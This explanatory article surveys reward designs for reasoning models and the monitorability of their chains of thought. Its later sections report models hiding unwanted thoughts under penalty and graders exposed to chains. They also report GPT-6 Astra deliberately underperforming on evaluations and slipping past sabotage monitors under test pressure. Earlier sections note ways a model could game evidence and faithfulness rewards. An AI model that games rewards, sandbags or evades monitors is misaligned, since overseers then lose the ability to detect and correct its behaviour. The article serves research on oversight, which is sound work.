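where "answer" is the outcome reward. If that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer earns 0.1 × F in total and a right one earns 1 + F. The table applies this to four possible lists for the question about the novel.

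| Passages named | Precision | Recall | F1 | F with β = 2 | Total if the answer is wrong | Total if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 and 59 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.56 |
| The right four and four others | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 1.83 |
| All 64 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.25 |
| Exactly the right four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

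A wrong answer earns at most 0.1, so the model can't earn a high reward by improving only its lists. This small reward still affects training when every answer in a group is wrong, because GRPO rescales reward differences within the group. If two wrong responses earned 0.06 and two earned 0.08, their advantages would be −1 and +1 respectively, the same as if two responses had been wrong and two right.

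Chen and colleagues trained three models and compared the results with those from supervised fine-tuning and from an outcome reward on the same data. RULER-QA and LongReason are synthetic tests, while LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about real documents. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Training | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | None | 62.8 | 30.4 | 49.3 |
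| | Fine-tuning | 64.7 | 31.2 | 49.6 |
| | Outcome reward | 67.8 | 32.4 | 49.6 |
| | LongRLVR | 80.3 | 36.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | None | 65.0 | 33.0 | 66.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 64.5 | 33.2 | 67.4 |
| | Outcome reward | 66.9 | 32.4 | 69.3 |
| | LongRLVR | 78.7 | 38.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | None | 75.2 | 40.2 | 73.6 |
| | Fine-tuning | 72.2 | 39.6 | 71.2 |
| | Outcome reward | 73.2 | 39.8 | 72.3 |
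| | LongRLVR | 88.9 | 46.5 | 78.4 |

The outcome reward helped the smaller models a little and made the largest slightly worse on all three tests. Adding the reward for passages raised every score, with gains of more than 11 points over the outcome reward alone on RULER-QA. The gains extended to documents longer than the 64,000-token maximum used in training. At 128,000 tokens, Llama scored 79.0% on RULER-QA, compared with 62.6% after training with the outcome reward alone.

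In another run, the 7-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for its list of passages. It became very good at naming the relevant ones, but the share of training questions it answered correctly stayed flat. Its LongBench v2 score rose quickly at first and later fell. Learning to find passages evidently helps, but a model can keep getting better at it without answering more questions correctly.

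### Model-written labels

Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model with 235 billion parameters, wrote the stored lists. Chen and colleagues first used a program to group passages on similar subjects within each of about 51,000 books, scientific papers and code collections. For each of four groups per document, the model wrote three questions with answers and listed the passages that each question needed. It then graded the results from 1 to 10. The program kept each document's best question if its grade was at least 9, which left 46,000 of roughly 600,000 candidates.

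This avoids the cost of human labelling, but the labels depend entirely on one model's assessment of its own work. In the example from the novel, passage 3 is labelled relevant, but Chen and colleagues explain the answer using only passages 29, 59 and 61. A model that left out passage 3 would lose credit even though it may not have needed it. The labels are also likely to miss useful passages, because the labelling model was given only one group of passages at a time. Citing an equally good passage from elsewhere in the document would count as a mistake.

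The method works better with higher-quality training questions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.6% on LongBench v2 after training on the best-graded questions, 36.6% with the middle grades and 34.8% with the worst. Even that lowest score was higher than the 32.4% from training on the best questions with an outcome reward, so the method seems to tolerate a fair number of bad labels. The difficulty of the questions mattered about as much as their quality. When Chen and colleagues removed the hard ones, the score fell to 35.8%.

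### Rewarding changes to a set of evidence

A score for the finished list of passages doesn't show which of the model's choices helped. It also gives no credit for noticing a misleading passage and setting it aside. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) gives the model a memory of evidence that it can edit before answering. The model can add a passage, drop one, or link two by explaining how they support the answer together. *MAVEN* rewards these edits one at a time.

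To score the memory, they use the measure from the previous section, the probability of the reference answer, but they take it from a separate model whose parameters stay fixed. This verifier, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, sees the question and the evidence in the memory but not the rest of the document. Let ℓ be the average of −log p over the tokens of the reference answer. The value of the memory is

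V = (ℓ with no evidence − ℓ with the memory) / ℓ with no evidence

V is 0 when the evidence doesn't help, close to 1 when it makes the answer nearly certain, and negative when it misleads the verifier.

Suppose a user asks how long a supplier has to deliver an order to Norway. Clause 4 of the contract allows 30 days in general, clause 31 allows 45 days for countries in Zone B, and schedule C lists Norway under Zone B. The table shows five actions the model takes, in order, with invented values.

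| Action | V afterwards | Change in V | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add clause 4 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Add clause 31 | 0.10 | +0.20 | 0.44 |
| Drop clause 4 | 0.20 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| Add schedule C | 0.80 | +0.60 | 0.42 |
| Link clause 31 and schedule C | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |

The reward for dropping a passage is the change in V. The reward for adding one is 0.6 times the change, plus 0.4 times the amount by which the final V would fall without that passage. Without this second term, the model would get little credit for a passage that becomes useful only once it has found another. Clause 31 raised V by 0.20 when the model added it. If schedule C alone adds nothing to V, removing clause 31 at the end would lower V by the full 0.80, so the reward for clause 31 is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.44. For schedule C, the method counts only 0.3 of the 0.60 rise, because it limits every immediate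 change to between −0.3 and 0.3.

The link's reward is the value that the two passages have only in combination, which is 0.80 − 0.20 − 0 = 0.60. A link between two passages that repeat each other would receive no reward.

With these figures, adding clause 4 and then dropping it earns 0.04 more than never adding it, so a model might learn to add bad passages just to drop them. Gao and Marttinen guard against this by allowing at most seven additions, three drops and four links per response.

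The final answer earns 1 if it contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares each action only with actions of the same type in the group, then multiplies the advantage by a weight: 0.5 for adding, 0.2 for dropping, 0.3 for linking and 1.0 for answering. Each action's tokens receive that action's advantage, so a response can lose credit for adding clause 4 and gain credit for dropping it. A single score for the whole response can't credit the two actions separately.

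The main comparison is with a reward that adds the F1 score of the final selection to the answer reward. The table gives LongBench v2 scores, averaged over three test runs.

| Reward | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Qwen3, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.9 | 38.0 | 43.7 |
| Answer | 32.0 | 38.8 | 43.5 |
| Answer and final selection | 33.0 | 40.1 | 44.6 |
| The same, with a prompt to explore | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.8 |
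| MAVEN | 36.6 | 43.5 | 48.8 |

MAVEN beat the best alternative by 3.2 to 4.0 points. On 150 separate test questions with known evidence, the Qwen2.5 model kept more than 85% of the needed passages, and it kept fewer misleading ones than the model rewarded for its final selection. Without the reward for dropping passages, it kept more misleading passages than any other version. Replacing the verifier with a different Qwen model changed the LongBench v2 scores by at most 0.2 points, so the method doesn't seem to depend on one particular verifier.

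In Gao and Marttinen's experiments, rewarding the final selection raised scores by only about one point over the outcome reward alone, compared with four to seven points in the LongRLVR experiments. But Gao and Marttinen used plain F1, without LongRLVR's extra credit for combining good evidence with a right answer, and trained on 9,000 questions instead of 46,000, so their result is weak evidence against LongRLVR. Llama 3.1, the only starting model both teams used, scored 36.2% on LongBench v2 with LongRLVR and 36.6% with MAVEN. MAVEN used about a fifth as many questions, but it also used a verifier and 2,000 worked examples of memory editing.

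MAVEN's reward needs only a reference answer, because the verifier measures how useful each passage is. However, Gao and Marttinen used known evidence passages to prepare the data. They chose questions that no single passage could answer, mixed in misleading passages written by a large model, and had the same model write the worked examples.

### Checking each step against the text

A model can misread passages even when they are the right ones. In one medical example, a model with a search tool is asked which metal has built up in a patient who has rings around the corneas and trouble with movement. The answer is copper, from Wilson disease. The model cites a retrieved passage about other conditions that resemble Wilson disease and concludes from it that the metal is probably lead. A reward for naming passages would not detect this error, because the model's mistake was in what it inferred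 from the passage.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) defines a step as faithful to the context if the supplied text supports every claim in it, or if the claims follow logically from that text. The researchers collected reasoning chains from ten models on questions that come with passages, and had people label 2,044 steps from 437 of the chains. Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, so a reward based only on the final answer would not have penalized those steps. The percentage may be different for ordinary output, because the researchers chose chains on which automatic judges had disagreed.

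An unfaithful step can also be true. One model was asked for the main international airport in the city where a footballer's team has its headquarters. It correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda, but it relied on its own knowledge that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which none of the passages mentioned, so the annotators marked that step as unfaithful. A lawyer reading a contract would probably want that strictness, but someone who only wanted to find the airport would not.

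To turn this into a reward, Pham and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a process reward model that judges whether each step is faithful. The policy's reward was the share of its steps judged faithful, plus a score for how closely the words of its answer matched the reference. The table compares this combined reward with the answer score alone. "Logic" covers exam questions about a short text, and "several passages" covers questions that require linking facts. Faithfulness is the percentage of steps that two larger models judged faithful.

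| Qwen3 model | Reward | Logic | Several passages | Faithfulness (Qwen judge) | Faithfulness (Gemma judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| | Answer | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| | Answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4 billion | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| | Answer | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| | Answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
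| 8 billion | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| | Answer | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| | Answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Rewarding only the answer made the smallest and largest models more accurate but less faithful to the text. Adding the step reward improved both accuracy and faithfulness at every size, although several of the gains are around a point. The accuracy gains are firmer evidence than the faithfulness gains, because the Qwen judge was one of the three models that labelled the scorer's training data, and another was a Gemma model. Part of the improvement in faithfulness may therefore be closer agreement with how those judges rate text.

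A model can also raise a reward based on the share of faithful steps by padding its chain with sentences that restate the passages. A chain with three faithful steps out of four scores 0.75, and adding four such sentences raises the score to 0.875. The inputs were short, with a median of 128 words for the logic questions and 1,562 for the others, so the results don't show that the scorer would work on a whole book.

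The example about copper and lead comes from *FaithMed*, in which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to search medical texts and reason from what they found. Clinicians wrote criteria for five steps: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. A language model then merged, rewrote or removed criteria that overlapped, rarely applied or gave nearly every response the same result. After a medical expert reviewed the changes, 15 of the original 26 criteria remained.

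During training, a language model judged each step only on the criteria that applied to it. For example, it judged a search on acquiring evidence, and a step that followed a search on appraising and applying the results. The algorithm then compared each step with others taken in a similar situation. The table shows average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
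|---|---|---|
| None (search by prompt only) | 38.6 | 52.5 |
| Answer | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Answer, and criteria scored over the whole response | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| Answer, and criteria scored step by step | 47.8 | 61.2 |

Scoring each response as a whole on the criteria helped very little. Most of the gain came from scoring each step separately, which is unusually clear evidence that finer credit assignment can matter. When the whole response gets one score, an early search gets credit or blame for how well the model later interpreted the results.

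The trained models still fell well short of the clinicians' standard. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model's score for applying evidence to the patient rose from 23.3 to only 41.4 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims.

### Training without evidence labels

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, use neither questions nor labels. A program removes two to eight paragraphs from a long document, leaves a numbered gap for each, and lists the paragraphs in random order. The model reasons about where each one belongs and then gives the order. Its reward is the share of paragraphs it placed correctly, provided it used each one exactly once.

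The original document provides the right answer without extra work. Partial credit also addresses the problem described at the start of this section. With eight paragraphs, a random order is entirely correct about once in 40,320 attempts, but on average it puts one paragraph in the right place, for a reward of 0.125. When Xiao and colleagues rewarded only perfect orders, the Qwen model did much worse, though Llama did about as well.

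They trained on 14,000 documents averaging 49,000 tokens, starting with two gaps per document and working up to eight. The average score on four kinds of RULER task rose from 68.9% to 72.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 58.8% to 67.1% for Llama 3.1. With 30,000 documents, the Qwen model gained nearly 10 points. However, the method is somewhat sensitive to the training setup. Training on 5,000 documents with the same number of gaps in each lowered the Qwen model's score by three to four points.

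The gains were smaller on questions about documents. The table compares the method's results with published results from Chen and colleagues for the same starting models.

| Training | Qwen2.5, RULER-QA | Qwen2.5, LongBench v2 | Llama 3.1, RULER-QA | Llama 3.1, LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 33.0 | 62.8 | 30.4 |
| Reconstruction, 14,000 documents | 68.3 | 33.8 | 61.2 | 30.4 |
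| LongRLVR, 46,000 labelled questions | 78.7 | 38.6 | 80.3 | 36.2 |

The rows come from different teams that used different amounts of data, so small differences mean little. The gap between reconstruction and LongRLVR is large enough to suggest that evidence labels are worth producing when the goal is to answer questions. Llama's improvement on RULER seems to have come from the other tasks, such as tracking variables and finding frequent words. This makes sense because reconstruction rewards knowing how the parts of a document fit together, whereas most passages are irrelevant to any given question.

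The methods differ widely in what a developer has to supply:

| Method | What earns the extra reward | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| LongRLVR | Naming the labelled passages | 46,000 questions with passage labels from a 235-billion-parameter model |
| MAVEN | Evidence that makes the reference answer more likely | Reference answers, a small verifier and 2,000 worked examples |
| GRACE | Steps that the text supports | A scorer trained on 6,915 chains labelled by three models |
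| FaithMed | Steps that meet clinical criteria | Clinicians' time and a model to judge every step in training |
| Reconstruction | Paragraphs in the right place | Long, well-organized documents |

### Naming a passage and using it

A model that names the right passages may still have reached its answer some other way. It might remember a well-known book from its original training, or find the answer while processing the document and then list passages that seem to justify it. LongRLVR would give the full reward in both cases. Giving the extra credit only for right answers encourages the model to produce good lists and right answers together, but it doesn't make the answer depend on the listed passages.

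The higher accuracy is indirect evidence of a connection, because training on passage numbers would be unlikely to improve answers by several points if finding passages had nothing to do with answering. But the improvement could come from the model's internal processing of the document, with the written list as a by-product. Determining whether the answer depends on the list requires a test of causal importance, such as changing the list or a named passage before the model answers. The LongRLVR and MAVEN experiments measured selection and accuracy but did not include such a test.

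MAVEN comes closest, because its reward depends partly on how the verifier's prediction changes when a passage is removed from the memory. Measuring the effect on the policy's answer instead would mean running the policy again on tens of thousands of tokens for every passage removed, while the verifier reads only a few short extracts. Gao and Marttinen therefore warn against treating the model's record of its evidence as a guaranteed account of how it reasoned.

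The verifier's test may be more useful for some purposes. If another reader can derive the answer from the named passages, a lawyer can check that answer by reading two clauses instead of the whole contract, however the model arrived at it. This works only if the memory holds the document's own words. MAVEN's instructions ask the model to summarize each passage and explain its relevance. If the verifier reads those summaries, a model could raise its reward by writing the answer into them.

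## Rewards for the length, language and readability of the reasoning

Most of the rewards described so far do not penalize a digression that leaves the answer unchanged, but the digression still uses computing time and keeps the user waiting. Developers therefore also base rewards on the length, language and readability of the chain. These rewards can lower accuracy and conflict with one another.

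### A penalty for long responses

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a penalty that compares a response of L tokens with a target length:

P = λ × (L − L_target) / L_target

The target is the median length of the correct responses in the GRPO group. Responses at or below the target receive no penalty. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty and was 1 in the experiments. At that setting, if the median is 4,000 tokens, a response of 6,000 tokens has a penalty of 0.5.

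This target allows for difficulty. Writing 1,000 tokens more than the median brings a penalty of 1.25 on an easy question with a median of 800 tokens, but only 0.1 on a hard one with a median of 10,000. However, the median falls as the model shortens its chains, and up to half of the right responses are always above it. The formula doesn't define a length that is short enough, so the pressure to shorten eases only when shorter chains start to produce fewer right answers.

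The simplest way to apply a length penalty is to subtract it from the reward for the whole response. This penalizes every token equally, including those in the decisive steps. When Li and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its responses became 57% shorter, but its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 83.4% to 79.5%.

### Penalizing the steps that add least

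Their own method, Step-wise Adaptive Penalization (SWAP), puts most of the penalty on steps that do little to make the right answer more likely. A program cuts the chain into steps of about 350 tokens and measures the log-probability of the reference answer after each one. In the chains they examined, only 4% of steps raised that log-probability by more than 0.5, and longer chains had a smaller share of such steps.

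A step earns a reward when it raises the answer's probability to a new high, as in Marginal Information Gain. Every step also receives a share of the length penalty, proportional to exp(−g/τ), where g is the change in the answer's log-probability during the step and τ controls how unequal the shares are. The table applies this to the earlier example, with a total penalty of 0.5 and a τ of 1. In that example, the probability of the right answer went from 0.10 to 0.30, then 0.25, then 0.60.

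| Step | Change in log-probability | Reward for a new high | Share of the penalty | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.10 | 1.10 | 17% | 1.01 |
| 2 | −0.18 | 0 | 62% | −0.31 |
| 3 | +0.88 | 0.69 | 21% | 0.59 |

The algorithm then rescales the rewards within the group and gives each token the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later steps. Before rescaling, the total for tokens in step 1 is 1.29. Splitting the penalty evenly across the three steps would give the same total, because it includes the whole penalty either way. Tokens in step 2 get 0.28, compared with 0.36 under an even split, so the useless step still gets some credit for the useful step after it, but less than it would under an even split. Wrong responses receive no step rewards and therefore no length penalty.

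Li and colleagues compared several versions on five mathematics benchmarks, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.7 | 9,775 |
| Length penalty on the whole response | 48.6 | 4,251 |
| Step rewards without a length penalty | 52.5 | 5,726 |
| Same fixed penalty for every step | 49.1 | 2,250 |
| Length penalty split evenly among steps | 53.4 | 4,676 |
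| SWAP | 53.4 | 3,486 |

SWAP shortened the responses by 64% and raised accuracy by 5.7 points. The version without a length penalty gained 4.8 points, so most of the accuracy gain came from other parts of the training. Concentrating the penalty on the weakest steps didn't improve accuracy compared with spreading it evenly, but it removed a further 25% of the tokens. That reduction is the best evidence that the measure identifies text the model doesn't need.

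Even the version without a penalty wrote 41% less than the original model. One likely reason is that training limited each response to 12,000 tokens, and the original model averaged more than that on the AIME.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, SWAP halved the length and raised accuracy from 64.2% to 66.8%. The best rival, a penalty on whole responses called Laser-D, reached 66.7% with about 500 more tokens, so applying the penalty step by step gave only a small advantage there. Li and colleagues weighted the step rewards at 0.3 and the right answer at 1. In the smaller model, step weights above about 0.4 sharply lowered AIME scores, which suggests that the penalty had begun to remove necessary reasoning.

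A step may also help a reader without making the answer more likely, for example by explaining why the model chose one method over another or by recording a doubt about the question. SWAP gives steps like these the largest share of the penalty.

### Low, medium and high effort

A fixed length penalty trains a model to favor brevity to the same degree for every user, but many products let users choose how much the model reasons. To offer that choice, a developer can put the desired length in the prompt and make the reward depend on it. L1, a 2025 method that Li and colleagues used for comparison, trains a model this way to answer accurately while keeping to a stated length. One version aims for exactly that length, and another treats it as a maximum.

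A hypothetical reward of this kind gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens the response is over or under the requested length. If the prompt specifies 1,000 tokens, a right answer gets 1 if the response is 1,000 tokens long and 0.7 if it is 4,000. If the prompt specifies 4,000, the two rewards are reversed. The model can get the full reward on both prompts only by matching its response length to the requested length.

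The same training works with a word instead of a number. A developer can attach a small budget to "low" and a large one to "high", or fine-tune the model on examples where "low" is followed by a short chain and "high" by a long one. At test time, the word works like the "Reasoning: low" line in gpt-oss. Some product settings also change something besides the chain. According to Raschka, the Ultra setting in GPT-5.6 probably uses about as much effort as Max but works faster by dividing the task among four subagents.

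Tight token budgets reduce accuracy. In the SWAP comparison, the two 7-billion-parameter L1 models used about 60% fewer tokens than the original model and scored 59.0%, a loss of 5.2 points. AdaptThink instead trains the model to decide, based on the problem's difficulty, whether to write a reasoning chain at all. Its 7-billion-parameter version used 24% fewer tokens and lost about one point.

Reasoning effort also affects how well someone can supervise a model by reading its chain. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, meaning that a second model could better predict properties of their behaviour, such as deception. It also found that a smaller model at higher effort could reach similar ability to a large model at low effort and was easier to monitor, but needed more computing power to run. OpenAI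 calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". A length penalty encourages shorter chains, which may reveal less.

### DeepSeek's reward for using one language

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain, and a check of the final answer gave it no reason to stop. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain

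If English is the target language, a 1,000-word chain of thought with 950 English words scores 0.95. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward for both reasoning problems and general requests.

Language scores usually differ between responses by much less than the point for a right answer. But when every response in a group is right, the accuracy scores cancel out, and after GRPO's rescaling even a difference of 0.02 in the language score can determine the advantages. On questions it has mastered, the model may therefore learn only from the language score.

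*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test with and without this reward, in which the reward caused a "slight degradation" in performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the resulting chains more readable. Performance might have dropped because switching languages sometimes helps the model reason, or just because training had a second goal. A small drop is consistent with both explanations.

The formula counts words but doesn't measure whether they make sense together, so a chain that lapses into unrelated English words would score 1.

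The language reward also doesn't depend on whether a thought is harmful. In R1's training, the pressure against harmful thoughts came from the safety model, which scored both the chain of thought and the answer, while the helpfulness model scored only the answer.

### Chains that people cannot read

Outcome rewards favour chains of thought that lead the model to correct answers, whether or not anyone else can follow them. The best-known example of a model whose chains drift into strange wording is OpenAI's o3, which repeats words such as "vantage" and "illusions" where they have no obvious meaning.

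A 2025 study tried to measure how common this is across 14 models, ten of them reasoning models, including R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The models answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond without seeing the answer options, and GPT-4o graded how hard their chains were to read. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible chains, usually in the later parts, and then returned to clear text for the answer. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1, almost never wrote illegible text, so reinforcement learning seemed to be the cause.

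The R1 results were unreliable. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran that experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, with the same code but a different company running the model. Each version used 100 questions, with three responses to each. The last two columns leave out answers that were partly right.

| Company running R1 | Average illegibility | Chains scoring 7 or more | Right answers | Wrong answers |
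|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original study) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The gibberish disappeared and the answers improved. On the questions where the original chains were hardest to read, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the first company ran the model. The study's author accepted that bad setups had contaminated the R1 results and added that the grader had sometimes given high scores to text that was merely hard to follow.

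The study's two other main experiments used QwQ, and the rerun did not cover them. In one, the author cut each chain where it became illegible and made the model answer from the readable part. Wrong answers rose by 36%, which suggests that the model was using the removed text. But the cut also removed any readable reasoning after that point, and cutting a clear chain equally early would probably also reduce accuracy somewhat.

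The other experiment sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and checked whether the more readable ones were right more often. They were right more often on some questions and less often on others, and the average correlation between readability and correctness was 0.06, close to zero. QwQ's illegible chains did not do better overall, as they should have if the model had found a private code that worked better than ordinary language. The strange text could still help the model about as much as clear text would.

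Several explanations remain for the cases that a faulty setup can't account for:

- Training may have been unstable, so that the model produces near-random text with no function.
- GRPO credits every token of a successful response. It may have preserved odd words that happened to come before useful steps, even though the words carry none of the reasoning themselves.
- The model may have compressed its reasoning into a form that people can't read. The missing correlation counts against this, at least for QwQ.
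- Later training may be responsible. In a few o3 chains from before its safety training, the long repetitive loops were much rarer than in the finished model, though some of the odd vocabulary was already there.

Evidence from one model may not apply to another. o3's odd vocabulary differs from the random fragments in the faulty R1 runs, and the rerun does not show what caused o3's vocabulary.

### Why developers try to keep graders from reading the chain

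A readable chain can give early warning of bad behaviour. While training one of its most advanced models, OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking in programming tasks. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o did much better when it could read the chain than when it saw only the actions and outputs of the model being trained.

Penalizing unwanted thoughts can teach a model to hide them while still behaving badly, so reasoning trained to look good is weaker evidence of good behaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe monitoring a model's reasoning as promising but possibly fragile, and ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

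OpenAI and Anthropic both consider it an error to let a grader that sets rewards see the chain of thought, but both have done so repeatedly. OpenAI built a system to detect such cases and found them in the training of several recent models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists incidents at Anthropic. The largest exposed about 8% of chains to the reward calculation during the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, smaller error also affected Opus 4.6.

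OpenAI concluded that its own mistakes had probably done little harm. Showing graders the chain had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the monitorability score unaffected.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, and the reviewer says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. The remaining doubt is about rare events. The affected grader scored 1.5% of responses during GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. If a few of those chains of thought had mentioned something alarming and received lower scores for it, the model could have stopped mentioning it while the average measurements stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance of such an effect at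 perhaps 3%. Even a bias too small to measure could accumulate over a very large training run.

Other parts of training can still influence the chain when it is hidden from graders. Rewards for outputs can change the chain because a model may carry the writing style it learns for its answers over to its reasoning. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on text from older ones, which can pass on the older models' habits. Redwood Research considers it plausible that both influences matter more than the accidental grading.

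### GPT-6 Astra's less informative chains

In March 2026, the evidence on whether models could disguise their reasoning was fairly reassuring. A study by OpenAI and several universities gave models instructions about their chains of thought, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in the reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the models tested followed such instructions less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed them 0.3% of the time when its chains were 10,000 characters long. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had reduced this ability more than tenfold.

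Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported a change for the worse in GPT-6 Astra, which controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

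OpenAI notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign of messages concealed inside ordinary text. But the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that OpenAI's standard evaluations also found less incriminating information in the chains of thought when Astra misbehaved. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's "across most output token lengths", so shorter chains alone are unlikely to explain the drop.

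A model's architecture, as well as its reward, may affect how readable its reasoning is. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers several times and so do more computation for each token they write. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies take the technique further, a model might do most of its reasoning without writing it down, and rules about graders would not make that reasoning readable.

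In November 2026, OpenAI researchers published an analysis of models from GPT-5 to Astra. According to Inc. Russia's summary, newer models can increasingly solve hard tasks without writing detailed steps, which the researchers linked to greater ability as well as to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. They also found that better control over its written reasoning did not always make a model better at evading monitors, so such control is only indirect evidence of risk.

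### The case for training readable chains

Even if no grader ever sees the chain, reinforcement learning may push a model towards private shorthand that a monitor can't read. Users also want to follow the reasoning behind an answer, which is why DeepSeek accepted a small loss of performance to make chains more readable. The Claude models in the 14-model study wrote legible chains and were among the strongest available, so strange language does not seem necessary for good reasoning. It is unclear how much of their legibility came from deliberate training and how much from habits learned in writing answers.

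The disagreement is largely about whether a developer can improve the form of a chain of thought without changing what it reveals. A reward that only counts words in the target language can hardly penalize a particular thought. Using a language model to grade clarity is riskier, because its scores can depend on the content and may favor chains that sound reasonable and cooperative. Fine-tuning on clean examples before reinforcement learning avoids a grader, but it may still train the model to make its reasoning look presentable.

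Developers can test for some of this damage. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. A developer could run the same training with and without a readability reward and compare the monitorability scores. This would catch a broad decline, but it could miss a model that had stopped mentioning one rare but important thing.

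## Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A monitor that reads the chain is most useful when the chain contains the reasoning that produced the answer. A model can write a careful derivation and still predict the answer from the question alone, as the contract example in the opening section showed. Researchers test which text a model uses by changing the chain or the question and checking whether the answer changes.

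### Cutting and altering the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out the standard tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the cutting test, they cut the chain off after each sentence in turn, asked the model for its answer, and counted how often that answer differed from the one it gave after the whole chain.

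In another test, researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

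The last two columns of the table give the rough share of answers that changed, averaged over all positions in the chain.

| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
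| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On easy science questions, the model gave nearly the same answers without its chain of thought. On the logic questions, the chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so answers can depend on the chain even when it barely improves them.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret in the mistake test than in the cutting test. The model wrote the rest of the chain itself, so it could have corrected the mistake, which would be a sign that it was using the chain.

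Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole chains with dots, which didn't improve accuracy, as in Wei and colleagues' earlier test. Accuracy barely changed when another model reworded the chains, so the benefit didn't come from a code hidden in the exact wording, at least in the model they tested.

Larger models depended less on their chains. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, dependence also fell as the models got larger and the sums got easier, probably because a more capable model can answer more questions without a chain.

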